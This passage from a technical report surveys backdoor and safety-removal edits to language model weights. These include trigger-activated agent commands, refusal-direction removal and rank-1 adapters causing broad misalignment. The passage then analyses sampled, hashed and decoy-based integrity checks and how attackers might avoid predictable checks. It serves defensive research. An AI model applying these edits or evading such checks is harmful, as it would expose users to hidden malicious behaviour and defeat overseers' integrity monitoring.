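All but one of the edits were in the model's last block. The exception, halfway through Qwen3.5-0.8B, needed a relative size of 7.56%, compared with 0.91% to 2.74% for the other edits to that model, and it lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 6.25 points. This result comes from a single session, but it suggests that an attacker who avoids the last block may have to make a larger and more damaging change.

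The remaining session produced the single-neuron edit to Llama-3.2-1B, which flipped 99.8% of positive reviews on IMDb and all of them on Yelp. Errors on the near misses rose by at most 0.05 points, and results on clean reviews did not change. This sharp boundary fits the threshold behaviour of neurons described earlier.

Both edits work almost perfectly, and both have rank one in every matrix they change. But the dense edit changed 22.47 million weights, about 3,700 times as many as the 6,144 that the single-neuron edit changed.

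The tests covered one editing model, one trigger, one prompt format and target models of up to about three billion parameters. The backdoor had to change only one word of output, which made the task easier.

### A command from seven neurons

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft extended single-neuron editing to longer outputs and larger models. They focused on *agents*, language models whose outputs include commands that software runs. If an agent has broad permissions, one short command can do serious damage.

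Lazarus gets its name from reusing *dormant* neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's ordinary predictions. The original idea came from an AI system, Anthropic's Claude Code, in February 2026. Large models have many dormant neurons for an attacker to choose from. Zeng and colleagues could switch off 128 in the last MLP layer of two models with almost no effect on ordinary text.

Zeng and colleagues edited Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. In each model, they rewrote fewer than ten neurons in the last MLP layer, roughly one for each token of a harmless test command. The trigger was an ordinary phrase, either in the user's request or in text that came up while the agent worked.

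Editing seven of Nemotron's more than 12,000 last-layer neurons made the model predict the whole command in 98.6% to 100% of triggered cases, depending on the set-up. An edit fitted to just 23 examples succeeded at least 98.8% of the time. Editing six neurons in Qwen worked less often, in 51.0% of cases when the edit was fitted to 23 examples and 83.7% when it was fitted to about 2,400. The command never appeared in tests without the trigger, which included 2,169 recorded runs in one of the Nemotron experiments.

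The edits may have made the model somewhat less capable. Qwen completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks before editing and 37 after either of two edits. Each task was attempted only once, so the difference of four could be due to chance.

Changing seven neurons alters seven rows in each of two matrices and seven columns in a third, so the change to each matrix has rank at most seven. If Nemotron's running vector has 4,096 numbers, as is common at its size, the edit covers about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the model. Zeng and colleagues do not give a relative size, but they note that such a backdoor makes large changes to a few weight vectors, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly.

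They also prove that one neuron per token is enough to produce a chosen sequence under certain conditions, mainly that the model's internal vectors for triggered and ordinary inputs are cleanly separable. The number of altered weights therefore depends on the length of the output and does not measure how much harm it could do.

These success rates come from recorded runs. The test supplied the preceding text, including the earlier tokens of the command, and checked whether the model predicted the next token. The attack might succeed less often when an agent acts freely. It was also less reliable when the command format varied. When one edit to Qwen had to work for several agent programs, each with its own format, it succeeded in 26% and 75% of cases for two formats it had been fitted to, and in 40% for a new format.

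### Removing refusal

A backdoor in a model's neurons can fit in a single layer. The best-known low-rank attack on safety training removes the refusal direction, which requires a rank-1 change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

Arditi and colleagues introduced this edit in 2024 and tested the direction in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The original models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and deleting the direction sharply reduced their refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction controls refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

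Some edited models complied with harmful requests far more often without a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% when it had its default system prompt and 79.9% when it had none. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The edited Qwen models complied with 75% to 84% either way. *WRDO* (Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that tripling the strength of the edit in Qwen3-8B-Base raised the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer from 22% to 81%, according to one automated judge.

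Many large models are now *mixture-of-experts* models, unlike those that Arditi and colleagues tested. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, applied the refusal edit to GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and 288 experts in most of its layers. They made a rank-1 change to each of the 12,479 matrices that write to the residual stream, 12,384 of which belong to experts.

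Before the edit, the model refused between 51% and 100% of the prompts in each of seven benchmarks of harmful prompts. Afterwards it refused between 8% and 48%, a reduction of 41 to 89 percentage points per benchmark. Of 799 prompts, the edit made the model stop refusing 546 and start refusing only two. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no detectable change, although the data are consistent with a drop of 3.7 points on one of them, MMLU.

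Shi and colleagues tested whether deleting any direction from 12,479 matrices would disrupt refusal. The original model refused 99.3% of 150 prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Removing the refusal direction cut this to 32.0%, while removing a random direction perpendicular to it left refusal at 98.7%. They tried only one random direction, but the difference is large enough that general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

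Raising the rank to two made little difference. When Shi and colleagues also removed a second direction, the model refused 30.7% or 25.3% of the prompts, depending on which second direction they chose, compared with 32.0% when they removed only one. They did not run the paired test that could show whether either decrease was real.

Most of the remaining refusals concerned violence, sexual content and hate. Shi and colleagues fitted new edits to those categories alone, at every rank from 1 to 12. None of the edits eliminated refusal, but on 73 further prompts they reduced it from 98.6% to between 20% and 47%. The rate did not fall steadily with rank; it was 38% at rank 1, 47% at rank 5 and 22% at rank 12. Higher-rank edits also left more answers unfinished, which lowers the refusal rate without making the model more compliant.

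How much of the model was edited mattered far more than the rank of the edit. Shi and colleagues simulated edits to separate groups of matrices while the model ran. Editing only the attention matrices reduced refusal by 3.9 points, only the ordinary and shared MLP matrices by 1.6, and only the experts by 14.8. Editing all three groups reduced it by 77.6 points, almost four times the sum of the separate effects. This fits the algebra of the edit, because any unedited matrix can write the deleted component back. An attacker who confined this edit to a few matrices would lose most of its effect, which helps a defender who can inspect only part of the model.

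Each expert has three matrices of equal size, and the edit changes one of them, so it covers about a third of the model, or some 100 billion weights. Shi and colleagues do not say how many of the stored values actually changed. GLM-5.3-Flash stores most of its weights as 8-bit numbers, and rounding restored part of the deleted component, about 5% in one attention matrix that they measured. The stored change is therefore only approximately rank-1, and its relative size in that matrix was 2.8%. Rounding also weakened the attack. The stored model's refusal rate was 9.4%, compared with 3.1% in a simulation without rounding.

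### Rank-1 adapters and broad misalignment

The edits described so far had a specific target, but training a low-rank adapter can also change a model's behaviour much more widely than its training data would suggest. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, leads a model to give malicious or dangerous answers to unrelated questions.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a rank-1 adapter could produce this effect, and it repeats their experiment. Rao and colleagues trained a single rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and used another language model to count the answers that were coherent but misaligned. These answers became much more common soon after training began, so the experiment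 reproduced the main finding.

Other reported features of the effect did not hold up. Training on about 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against further harmful training. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's direction, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment. The turn appeared in the first round of harmful training but not in later rounds, so it is not a reliable sign of harmful changes to the weights.

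Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, measured how the effect varies with rank. They trained adapters on every linear layer of Qwen2.5-32B, using 6,000 examples of insecure code, and collected 800 answers to unrelated questions at each rank. The share of misaligned answers fell as the rank rose:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose answers |
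|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The last column matters because models trained on code at higher ranks often answered in code, which could have hidden misaligned views. The decline persists when only prose answers are counted. Full fine-tuning on the same data produced misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

As a control, Drake and Eberstadt trained other models on secure solutions to the same coding tasks. At rank 32, training on insecure code produced 3.3 percentage points more misalignment than training on secure code (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.3). With full fine-tuning, they detected no difference. The rates vary noticeably between runs. The repeated rank-32 runs averaged 3.4%, compared with 5.1% in the table.

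Drake and Eberstadt suggest that an adapter of very low rank lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so the easiest way for it to fit the data is to strengthen a general "misaligned persona" that the model already contains. In their account, a larger adapter can learn the narrow skill without strengthening the persona. As evidence, they found that low-rank training moved the model's internal vectors towards a direction associated with misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. The idea is also consistent with the mathematics results described earlier, where tiny adapters seemed to bring out existing abilities.

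The pattern depends on both model scale and training data. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32B model on bad medical advice, which is openly harmful, produced about 22% misaligned answers. The data may explain why Rao and colleagues could misalign a 14B model with a rank-1 adapter when Drake and Eberstadt could not. Rao and colleagues used risky financial advice, which is also openly harmful, while Drake and Eberstadt used insecure code, which is not.

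All these results come from one family of models, and some from a single training run. They still show that a defender can't treat rank as a measure of danger, because when Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32B model on insecure code, the lowest-rank change had the worst effect.

### A small edit that may not be low-rank

An edit can also change a tiny share of a model's weights without being low-rank. The demonstration by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, mentioned earlier, is probably an example. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked the memory component found in some recent models. This component uses the last few tokens to look up learned vectors in a very large table, and a gate determines how much of the result enters the residual stream.

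Fogel and colleagues' main target was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters, 51 billion of them in the memory table. They left the table unchanged and trained only the six arrays of weights that process and gate its output. These arrays hold 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the model.

The backdoor made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests when a meaningless string, the trigger, appeared. Every test prompt also contained a fixed *jailbreak*, wording meant to get round a model's refusals. On 115 requests from HarmBench, the edited model gave harmful help in 47.8% of cases with the trigger and 0.9% without it, compared with 3.5% and 1.7% for the original model. A second version, trained on a different set of requests, gave harmful help in 64.0% of 50 cases with the trigger and in none without it. It answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared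 with 87 for the original.

Fogel and colleagues used a 14.2-million-parameter model to check that the backdoor worked through the memory component. An attack that also changed a few rows of the table succeeded 96.6% of the time. When they replaced the retrieved vectors with the original ones, the success rate fell to 0.15%, even though the trigger was still in the input. An attack that trained only the surrounding weights and left the table frozen still succeeded 90.3% of the time.

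This training did not limit the rank of the change. Almost all of the 32.8 million weights belong to two matrices, one of 10,240 by 2,560 and one of 2,560 by 2,560, so the change to each could have a rank as high as 2,560. Fogel and colleagues do not report the actual rank. The rank may be low, but the small share of altered weights is not evidence of that.

### The edits compared

The edits known to be low-rank change anywhere from about six thousand to perhaps a hundred billion weights. In the table, figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the matrix dimensions, and the rest are reported measurements.

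| Edit and model | Main result | Rank in each matrix | Weights altered | Matrices touched | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense backdoor, SmolLM3-3B (Liu and colleagues) | Flipped 100% of positive reviews | 1 | 22.47 million | 1 | 0.54% |
| Single-neuron backdoor, Llama-3.2-1B (Liu and colleagues) | Flipped 99.8% (IMDb) and 100% (Yelp) | 1 | 6,144 | 3* | Not reported |
| Dormant-neuron backdoor, Nemotron-Terminal-8B (Zeng and colleagues) | Predicted the full command in at least 98.6% of triggered cases | At most 7* | About 86,000* | 3 | Not reported |
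| Refusal removal, 13 chat models (Arditi and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with a system prompt, 79.9% without | 1 | Not reported | All that write to the residual stream | Not reported |
| Refusal removal, GLM-5.3-Flash (Shi and colleagues) | Refusal fell by 41 to 89 points | 1 before rounding | Up to about 100 billion* | 12,479 | 2.8% in one matrix |
| Rank-1 adapter, Qwen2.5-14B (Rao and colleagues) | Misaligned answers became much more common | 1 | Not reported | 1 | Not reported |
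| Adapters of rising rank, Qwen2.5-32B (Drake and Eberstadt) | 10.4% misaligned at rank 1, 1.3% at rank 64 | 1 to 64 | Not reported | Every linear layer | Not reported |
| Memory-component backdoor, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Fogel and colleagues) | Harmful help in 47.8% of cases with the trigger, 0.9% without | Not reported, at most 2,560* | 32.8 million | 6 | Not reported |

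## Checking a random sample of the weights

The simplest partial check picks weights at random and compares each one with its value in a reference copy. The fewer weights an edit changes, the more the defender has to read to detect it, from a few hundred for some edits to nearly the whole model for others.

### The chance of catching a change

Suppose that a model has $N$ weights, an attacker has altered $s$ of them, and a defender compares $m$ different weights chosen uniformly at random. The first weight drawn is unaltered with probability $(N-s)/N$. If so, $N-1$ weights remain, of which $N-s-1$ are unaltered, so the second is also unaltered with probability $(N-s-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. The check misses the change only if every draw is unaltered, so the probability of detection is

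$$P = 1-\frac{N-s}{N}\cdot\frac{N-s-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-s-m+1}{N-m+1}\;\approx\;1-\left(1-\frac{s}{N}\right)^{m}.$$

The approximation assumes that every draw has the same chance of finding a changed weight as the first. It is very close when the sample is a small part of the model, and otherwise it slightly understates the chance of detection.

The row change $R$ and the scattered change $S$ from the first section each alter four entries of a 4 by 4 matrix. If the defender reads four of the 16 entries at random, the exact formula gives a 72.8% chance of detecting either change (the approximation gives 68.4%). $R$ has rank one and $S$ has rank four, but rank does not affect the chance of detection. The size of the change to each entry does not affect it either, provided that the comparison is exact.

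When the attacker has altered only a few weights, it is easier to calculate from the altered weights. Each has an $m/N$ chance of being sampled, so the sample misses all $s$ of them with probability about $(1-m/N)^s$.

This argument is standard in research on auditing remote storage. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) proposed a way for customers to check whether a storage company still has their file without downloading it. The customer names some random blocks of the file, and the company returns a short proof that it can compute only from those blocks. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer account by the same group, gives an example in which the company has corrupted 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks. Asking about 460 of them reveals the corruption with a probability above 99%. The approximation gives a consistent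 result, since the chance of missing the corruption is $0.99^{460}$, or 0.0098. A file a thousand times as long would still need only about 460 blocks, because the number depends on the share that is corrupt. In the group's tests, sampling cut the time to verify a 64-megabyte file from 1.8 seconds to 0.4.

### Sample sizes for four changes

For 99% detection, $(1-s/N)^m$ has to fall to 0.01. Solving for $m$ gives

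$$m=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-s/N)}\approx 4.6\,\frac{N}{s}.$$

The dense rank-1 edit to SmolLM3-3B altered 22.47 million of about 3.08 billion weights, or 0.73%, so the defender needs about 630 readings to catch it. The single-neuron edit that Liu and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B altered 6,144 of 1.24 billion weights, or about one in 200,000, so catching it takes about 930,000 readings.

Bit-flip attacks alter far fewer weights. In one test in Liu, Yin and colleagues' *NeuroPots*, a study of defences against these attacks, the attacker needed 14 flips to reduce the image classifier ResNet-20 to random guessing. If the 14 flips land on different weights, independently of one another, the second formula shows that a 99% chance of detection requires reading $1-0.01^{1/14}$, or 28%, of the weights. (The first formula would give 33%, because it ignores the benefit of never reading the same weight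 twice.) If only one weight is altered, a 99% chance of detection requires reading 99% of the weights.

| Change | Weights altered | Highest possible rank in a matrix | Sample for 99% detection | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense edit, SmolLM3-3B | 22.47 million | 1 | 630 | 0.00002% |
| Single-neuron edit, Llama-3.2-1B | 6,144 | 1 | 930,000 | 0.075% |
| Independent bit flips, model of 1.24 billion weights | 14 | 14 | 350 million | 28% |
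| One weight, same model | 1 | 1 | 1.23 billion | 99% |

Three of these changes have rank one, but detecting them requires reading anywhere from 630 weights to almost the entire model. The number depends on the change's support (how many weights it alters), not its rank. Making an edit sparser therefore makes it harder to detect by sampling.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) applies the same bound to compressed language models. Its example is a model with seven billion weights, stored in 27 million groups of 256. If an attacker has altered 100 groups, a random sample of 810,000 groups, or 3% of the model, is enough to catch the change with 95% probability. A verifier who needs cryptographic evidence for each sampled group would have to download up to 0.65 gigabytes of it. Both the sample and the download grow as the attacker alters fewer groups, so Liu and Tsai prefer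 to check everything where possible.

### What to sample

The table counts individual weights, but a drive typically reads at least four kilobytes at a time, which is a page of 2,048 weights at two bytes each. Llama-3.2-1B fills about 605,000 such pages. A random sample of 930,000 weights, 0.075% of the total, would fall on 78% of them, so the defender would have to read most of the file.

It makes more sense to choose pages at random and compare everything on them. The neuron's output weights form a 2,048-number column of a matrix that the usual file layout stores row by row, so each number lands on a different page. About one page in 300 therefore contains an altered weight, and checking about 1,360 random pages, or 5.6 megabytes, gives a 99% chance of including at least one such page. But the defender needs a trusted copy or digest of every page, since any page might be chosen.

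The easiest way to find a dense edit is to sample every weight matrix. The edit to SmolLM3-3B changed 99.7% of the entries in one matrix, so a single random entry from that matrix has a 99.7% chance of revealing it. The model has about 250 weight matrices, and checking one random entry from each is slightly more likely to find the edit than checking 630 random entries from the whole model.

Sampling whole layers is a poor way to find an edit to a single layer. SmolLM3-3B has 36 layers, and any three of them hold more than 230 million weights. Three random layers include the edited one with a probability of only 1/12, whereas 630 scattered weights would catch the dense edit 99% of the time. Once the defender has read a few weights in an untouched layer, reading the millions of others there adds almost no information. Sampling by layer does make the reference copy very compact, since it needs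 only one digest per layer.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how block size affects the chance of detecting tampering in a system that audits a cloud provider's fine-tuning. In their example, the provider tampers with a tenth of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, packed into as few blocks of layers as possible, and the customer checks half of the blocks. The customer catches the tampering 50.0% of the time with four layers per block and 74.9% of the time with two, because the altered layers then span two blocks instead of one. If the provider had altered only one layer, smaller blocks would not have changed the chance of detection, although each would have taken less work to check.

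### Secret samples and fixed ones

A defender who reads three layers per round can make up for the low odds of detection by repeating the check. If each round uses a fresh random choice of layers, the edit goes undetected for $k$ rounds with probability $(11/12)^k$, which drops below 1% after 53 rounds. Detection takes 12 rounds on average. At one round an hour, the average delay is half a day, with a small chance of more than two days.

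Detection is harder in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes sampled proofs that a language model computed its output correctly. Each audit in its benchmark samples three of 161 chunks of the computation, so if only one chunk is invalid, the audit has a 1.863% chance of selecting it. A 99% chance of detection would take 245 independent audits. A stronger proof for each chunk wouldn't help, because it wouldn't make the invalid chunk more likely to be selected.

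Repeating the check helps only if the defender changes which layers are read. Suppose the defender always reads the same three layers, and the attacker doesn't know which. The chance of having caught the edit is 1/12 after the first round and still 1/12 after a thousand, because every round reads the same layers. If the attacker does know which layers are read, the chance is zero, because the attacker can edit a different one.

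Checking all the layers in a random order, without repeats, is a more efficient way to find a permanent change. It covers all 36 layers in 12 rounds and finds the edit after 6.5 rounds on average, whereas 53 independent rounds would read 159 layers and still leave a 1% chance of missing it. However, later rounds become easier to predict. An attacker who can watch the checks and rewrite the weights between them could move the edit into a layer the defender has just checked.

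Some defenders want to check certain layers more often than others. *TensorCommitments* (2026), another proposal for verifying a model's computations, analyses a compromise in which the defender checks a preferred set of layers with some fixed probability and otherwise chooses at random from all the layers. The attacker then cannot count on any layer going unchecked. In the 36-layer example, a defender who used each method half of the time would check any given layer outside the preferred set with a probability of 1/24 per round. Catching an edit there with 99% probability would take 109 rounds, about twice as many as with purely random choices.

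When the sample is drawn matters as much as whether it is random. In the system that Jin and colleagues describe, the customer chooses which blocks to audit only after the provider has handed over digests of its work, which commit it to one version. They warn that audits during training can leak information about the customer's habits, and the provider can shift its tampering to blocks that seem less likely to be checked. *NanoZK* (2026), which checks a model's most sensitive layers first, also requires the auditor either to keep the selection strategy hidden or to accept that detection is only probabilistic.

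### When changes cluster

The 28% figure for 14 bit flips assumes that the flips land independently. Real attacks choose their targets, and several flips may hit the same neuron. A defender who monitors neurons will then catch either all of those flips or none, so together they raise the chance of detection no more than a single flip would.

Liu, Yin and colleagues tested random monitoring as a baseline for their own defence, which plants decoys called honey neurons to attract the attacker's flips. Random monitoring had to cover at least 50% of the neurons to detect more than 90% of attacks. In a network that normally took 1.13 milliseconds to process an input, monitoring half of the neurons added 1.82 milliseconds, so processing took 2.6 times as long.

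With 14 independent flips, checking 15% of the neurons should have detected about 90% of attacks, since $0.85^{14}$ is about 0.10. Checking half should have missed only one attack in 16,384. A detection rate of just over 90% when checking half the neurons is about what three or four independent flips would produce.

Clustering probably explains part of the gap. In three trial attacks on ResNet-20, with 20 flips each, Liu, Yin and colleagues found that every attack concentrated on a few layers, which makes flips more likely to share a neuron. No layer received a flip in all three trials, which suggests that monitoring a fixed set of layers would work poorly. The number of flips also varied between attacks, with a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 6 for one method. A 90% chance of detecting an attack that succeeds with only seven flips requires 28% coverage, even if the flips are independent.

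The gap may also exist because planting honey neurons makes a network easier to damage. ResNet-20 with honey neurons failed after four or five flips on average. For that many independent flips, 90% detection requires covering 37% to 44% of the neurons, which is not far from the measured 50%. Liu, Yin and colleagues do not say whether they ran the baseline on the original network or the one with honey neurons, so it is hard to know how much of the gap is due to clustering. In either case, a defender who bases the calculation on the number of flips needed to damage an unprotected network may check far too few neurons.

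### Running the check

A sampled check takes five steps:

1. **Decide which copy to test.** This should be the copy that serves users, in memory if the concern is bit flips. If somebody else runs the model, asking them for the sampled values isn't enough, because they could answer from an intact copy while running an altered one. Provable data possession shows that a server has the right file, not that it uses it.
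2. **Set the sample size.** Choose the smallest change worth catching and count how many units it would alter, whether the units are weights, pages or layers. The formula then gives the number to read. If changes might cluster, count the affected units rather than the altered weights.
3. **Draw the sample late and in secret.** Use random numbers that the attacker can't predict, and draw them only once the attacker can no longer respond. Include the embedding matrix, the biases and the normalisation weights, or an attacker can use whatever the sample leaves out.
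4. **Compare the stored bits exactly.** One mismatch is enough to fail the model. The defender should then compare every weight to learn how far the change extends.
5. **Repeat with a fresh sample.** This matters most for a model in continuous use. A downloaded file doesn't change by itself, so the defender can take one large sample instead of many small ones.

When the comparison is reliable, most failures happen because the random sample misses everything that was tampered with. *SciCheck* (2026) reports a test with forged records of training runs, in which some segments of the training had never taken place. The verifier re-ran ten random segments from each record. Of 22 forged records that passed, 21 passed because none of the ten segments was fabricated.

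### Tolerances

The formula takes $s$ to be the number of altered weights, which is right only if the defender compares weights exactly. If the defender ignores differences below some tolerance, $s$ is the smaller number of weights whose change exceeds it. If nine tenths of the changes in the dense edit fell below the tolerance, the required sample would rise from 630 to about 6,300. If all of them did, the defender would miss the edit even after reading every weight.

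Allowing a tolerance makes sampling less effective against small dense edits, which are otherwise the easiest for it to find. The edit to the SmolLM3-3B matrix had a relative size of only 0.54%, so with a tolerance of 1% of the matrix's root-mean-square weight, at least 70% of the matrix's entries would pass as unchanged. The single-neuron edit replaced the neuron's weights outright, so the same tolerance would probably hide little of it.

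A defender who compares stored weights with an identical copy doesn't need to allow for small differences. A tolerance is necessary when comparing the results of separate calculations, or when the defender has only a converted copy, which a later section covers. Jin and colleagues faced the first case when they recomputed a model's internal vectors on different hardware. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding errors were often as large as the manipulations they wanted to detect. Switching to 32-bit numbers made the errors three to four orders of magnitude smaller, which left a clear gap between them and the manipulations.

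### Changes too small to sample

Finding a single altered weight takes a lot of checking, however the sample is chosen. Ateniese and colleagues had the same problem with single corrupted blocks in a file. They use an error-correcting code to add redundant data to the file, which makes small changes harmless because the owner can repair a few bad blocks. An attacker who wants to do lasting damage must then corrupt many blocks, and a random sample is likely to include at least one of them. Ateniese and colleagues estimate that, with reasonable settings, this lowers the chance of a successful attack from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

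*SANAI* (2026) embeds redundant data for error correction in a neural network's own weights. In tests on Qwen2-0.5B with 1 to 100 bit flips, it detected every attack and restored the exact original weights in all 20 trials. This method suits a model that an attacker alters in memory. Like any reference copy, it offers no protection if a republisher altered the weights before anyone computed the redundant data.

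## Checking only the layers or neurons thought most at risk

Random sampling gives every weight the same chance of inspection, which wastes effort if an attacker is more likely to alter some weights than others. Several defences instead check only the few layers, or few per cent of neurons, predicted to be the most likely targets. In their developers' tests, these defences have caught almost every bit-flip attack. But the predictions are based on how bit-flip attackers choose weights, and an attacker making a low-rank edit chooses differently.

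### Why bit-flip attacks are predictable

Models on small devices often store each weight as an 8-bit integer. In the usual format the top bit stands for −128, so flipping it turns 5 (00000101) into −123 (10000101). But random flips do little harm to most models stored this way. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 300 random flips in a model that controls a robot arm, and its success rate on simulated tasks fell from 88% to 80%. When they instead made three well-chosen flips, it fell to zero.

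Attackers choose which bits to flip by ranking them by the gradient of the model's *loss*, its measured error on some sample data. The gradient shows how quickly the loss would rise if a weight changed. Attackers are selective because every flip takes time and not every memory cell will flip. According to *Crossfire* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025), researchers in the field consider more than 25 flips difficult and treat 50 as an upper limit. With so few flips, an attacker who wants to ruin a model has to hit its most sensitive weights, and a defender can work out which ones those are.

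### Hashing the most sensitive layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, rank a network's layers by sensitivity and check only those at the top. Their score for a weight $p$ estimates what would happen to the loss $\mathcal L$ if the weight changed sign. Going from $p$ to $-p$ is a change of $-2p$, so the loss changes by roughly $-2p\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial p$. Squaring this and dropping the constant gives

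$$S(p)=\left(p\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial p}\right)^2 .$$

A standard gradient calculation on a small set of examples scores all the weights at once. A layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores, because the attack seldom hits one layer more than about five times.

This is a rough model of the attack. Flipping the top bit turns 5 into −123, not −5. Kummer and colleagues also point out that attackers tend to flip the top bits of weights near zero, which get low $S(p)$ scores because they are small. The ranking still works, probably because the attacker and the defender both use the same gradients.

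For each chosen layer, the defender computes an 8-bit *Pearson hash*. It needs a table $T$ that lists the numbers 0 to 255 in a random order. The hash starts at zero and takes in the layer's weights one byte at a time:

$$h_i=T\,[\,h_{i-1}\oplus x_i\,],$$

where $x_i$ is the next weight and $\oplus$ (exclusive or) combines two bytes bit by bit. Each step is reversible, so two different values of $h_{i-1}$ can't lead to the same $h_i$ if the next weight is the same. If a single weight in the layer has changed, the hash goes wrong at that weight and stays wrong to the end. With two or more changed weights, a later change can cancel the effect of an earlier one, but only one of the 256 possible values for the last changed weight does so. The chance of an accidental match is therefore 1/256, or 0.4%. Javaheripi and Koushanfar confirmed this rate by altering between 2 and 16 values in a stream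 of 1,000.

They ran 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers. Hashing one layer was enough to detect every attack on VGG11 and AlexNet. ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 needed two hashed layers, ResNet-34 needed three, and MobileNetV2 needed five of its 53. Each hashed layer takes 257 bytes of storage, nearly all of it for the table, and the checks added well under 1% to the running time.

The check missed none of the fifty attacks, but its true miss rate could still be almost 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Detecting an attack is also easier than finding all of its flips. Javaheripi and Koushanfar had to hash seven of ResNet-18's 21 layers and eight of ResNet-20's 20 to catch every flip, so a fair number of flips were outside the top two layers.

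Hashing two layers was enough to detect attacks on ResNet-20, although no single layer received a flip in all three trial attacks by Liu, Yin and colleagues. A flip in either hashed layer reveals the attack, so one layer can detect attacks that miss the other.

The larger gap is that Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker knows which layers the defender hashes, but test an attack that doesn't use that knowledge. The defender feeds weights into the hash in a secret order, which makes the hash hard to forge but doesn't stop an attacker from altering a layer that isn't hashed.

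*Weight-encoding detection*, a method from 2020, also starts from sensitive weights in a few layers, but it trains a very small neural network to turn them into a detection key instead of hashing them. In a comparison that Javaheripi and Koushanfar compiled from published results on three classifiers, it detected 96% to 100% of attacks but also flagged 4% to 12% of intact models. It needed 26 to 302 kilobytes of storage, while the hashes needed 0.5 to 1.3 kilobytes. An exact hash never gives a false alarm when the weights are unchanged, so there seems to be little reason to train a detector if the defender has a reference copy.

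### Planting neurons as bait

A defender can try to influence which weights an attacker picks instead of predicting them. Liu, Yin and colleagues do this with honey neurons, which are ordinary neurons altered to attract the attacker's search. In the simplest version, the defender multiplies a neuron's activation $o$ by a factor $\gamma$, typically 2, and divides each of its outgoing weights $w$ by the same factor. The next layer still receives $(w/\gamma)(\gamma o)=wo$. But if a bit flip adds $\delta$ to the stored weight, the next layer's input shifts by $\gamma o\,\delta$ instead of $o\,\delta$. The attacker's search follows the gradient, which is also $\gamma$ times as large for that weight.

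For ResNet-20, Liu, Yin and colleagues planted two such decoy neurons in each of ten layers, about 2.8% of the total. (In networks of this type, "neuron" here means a whole feature map.) A checksum over the decoys' outgoing weights detects changes, and a clean copy in protected memory allows a quick repair. The check added 0.11 milliseconds to each inference, about 6% of the time added by checking a random half of the neurons. Adding the decoys lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points across six networks.

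The method detected every attack in the main tests. These included three standard attacks, one of which changes the answers only for chosen inputs, and four by attackers who knew that the network contained decoys but not where. Repair was less reliable when the attackers knew about the decoys. Restoring the watched weights brought accuracy back to within three points in 75% to 82% of those cases on average, compared with 85% to 90% after the standard attacks. All of the attacks relied on gradients, which Liu, Yin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

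Kummer and colleagues tested honey neurons independently on *graph neural networks*, which process data such as the structure of molecules. The detection rate was again close to 100%. However, the method can't detect changes outside the decoys, and it restored the exact original weights in only 5% of trials after a 15-flip attack designed for these networks. Kummer and colleagues' own defence adds a hash of every layer to detect changes outside the decoys.

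An attacker who knows where all the honey neurons are can avoid them, and Liu, Yin and colleagues concede that this defeats the basic defence. Their countermeasure makes every neuron in the most sensitive layers a honey neuron and reduces the sensitivity of some neurons elsewhere, which leaves the attacker only poor targets. This raised the number of bit flips needed to ruin ResNet-20 from 14 to between 82 and 243, depending on the number of honey neurons, and the defender had to check at most 2.4% of the weights.

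The decoys don't detect an attacker who avoids them, but avoiding them means altering about 17 times as many weights, 243 instead of 14. An attacker limited to 50 flips may well be unable to do this. A republisher or an insider who can write to the file can alter 243 weights as easily as 14, and 243 is still less than 0.1% of the network.

### How much it costs to avoid the protected layers

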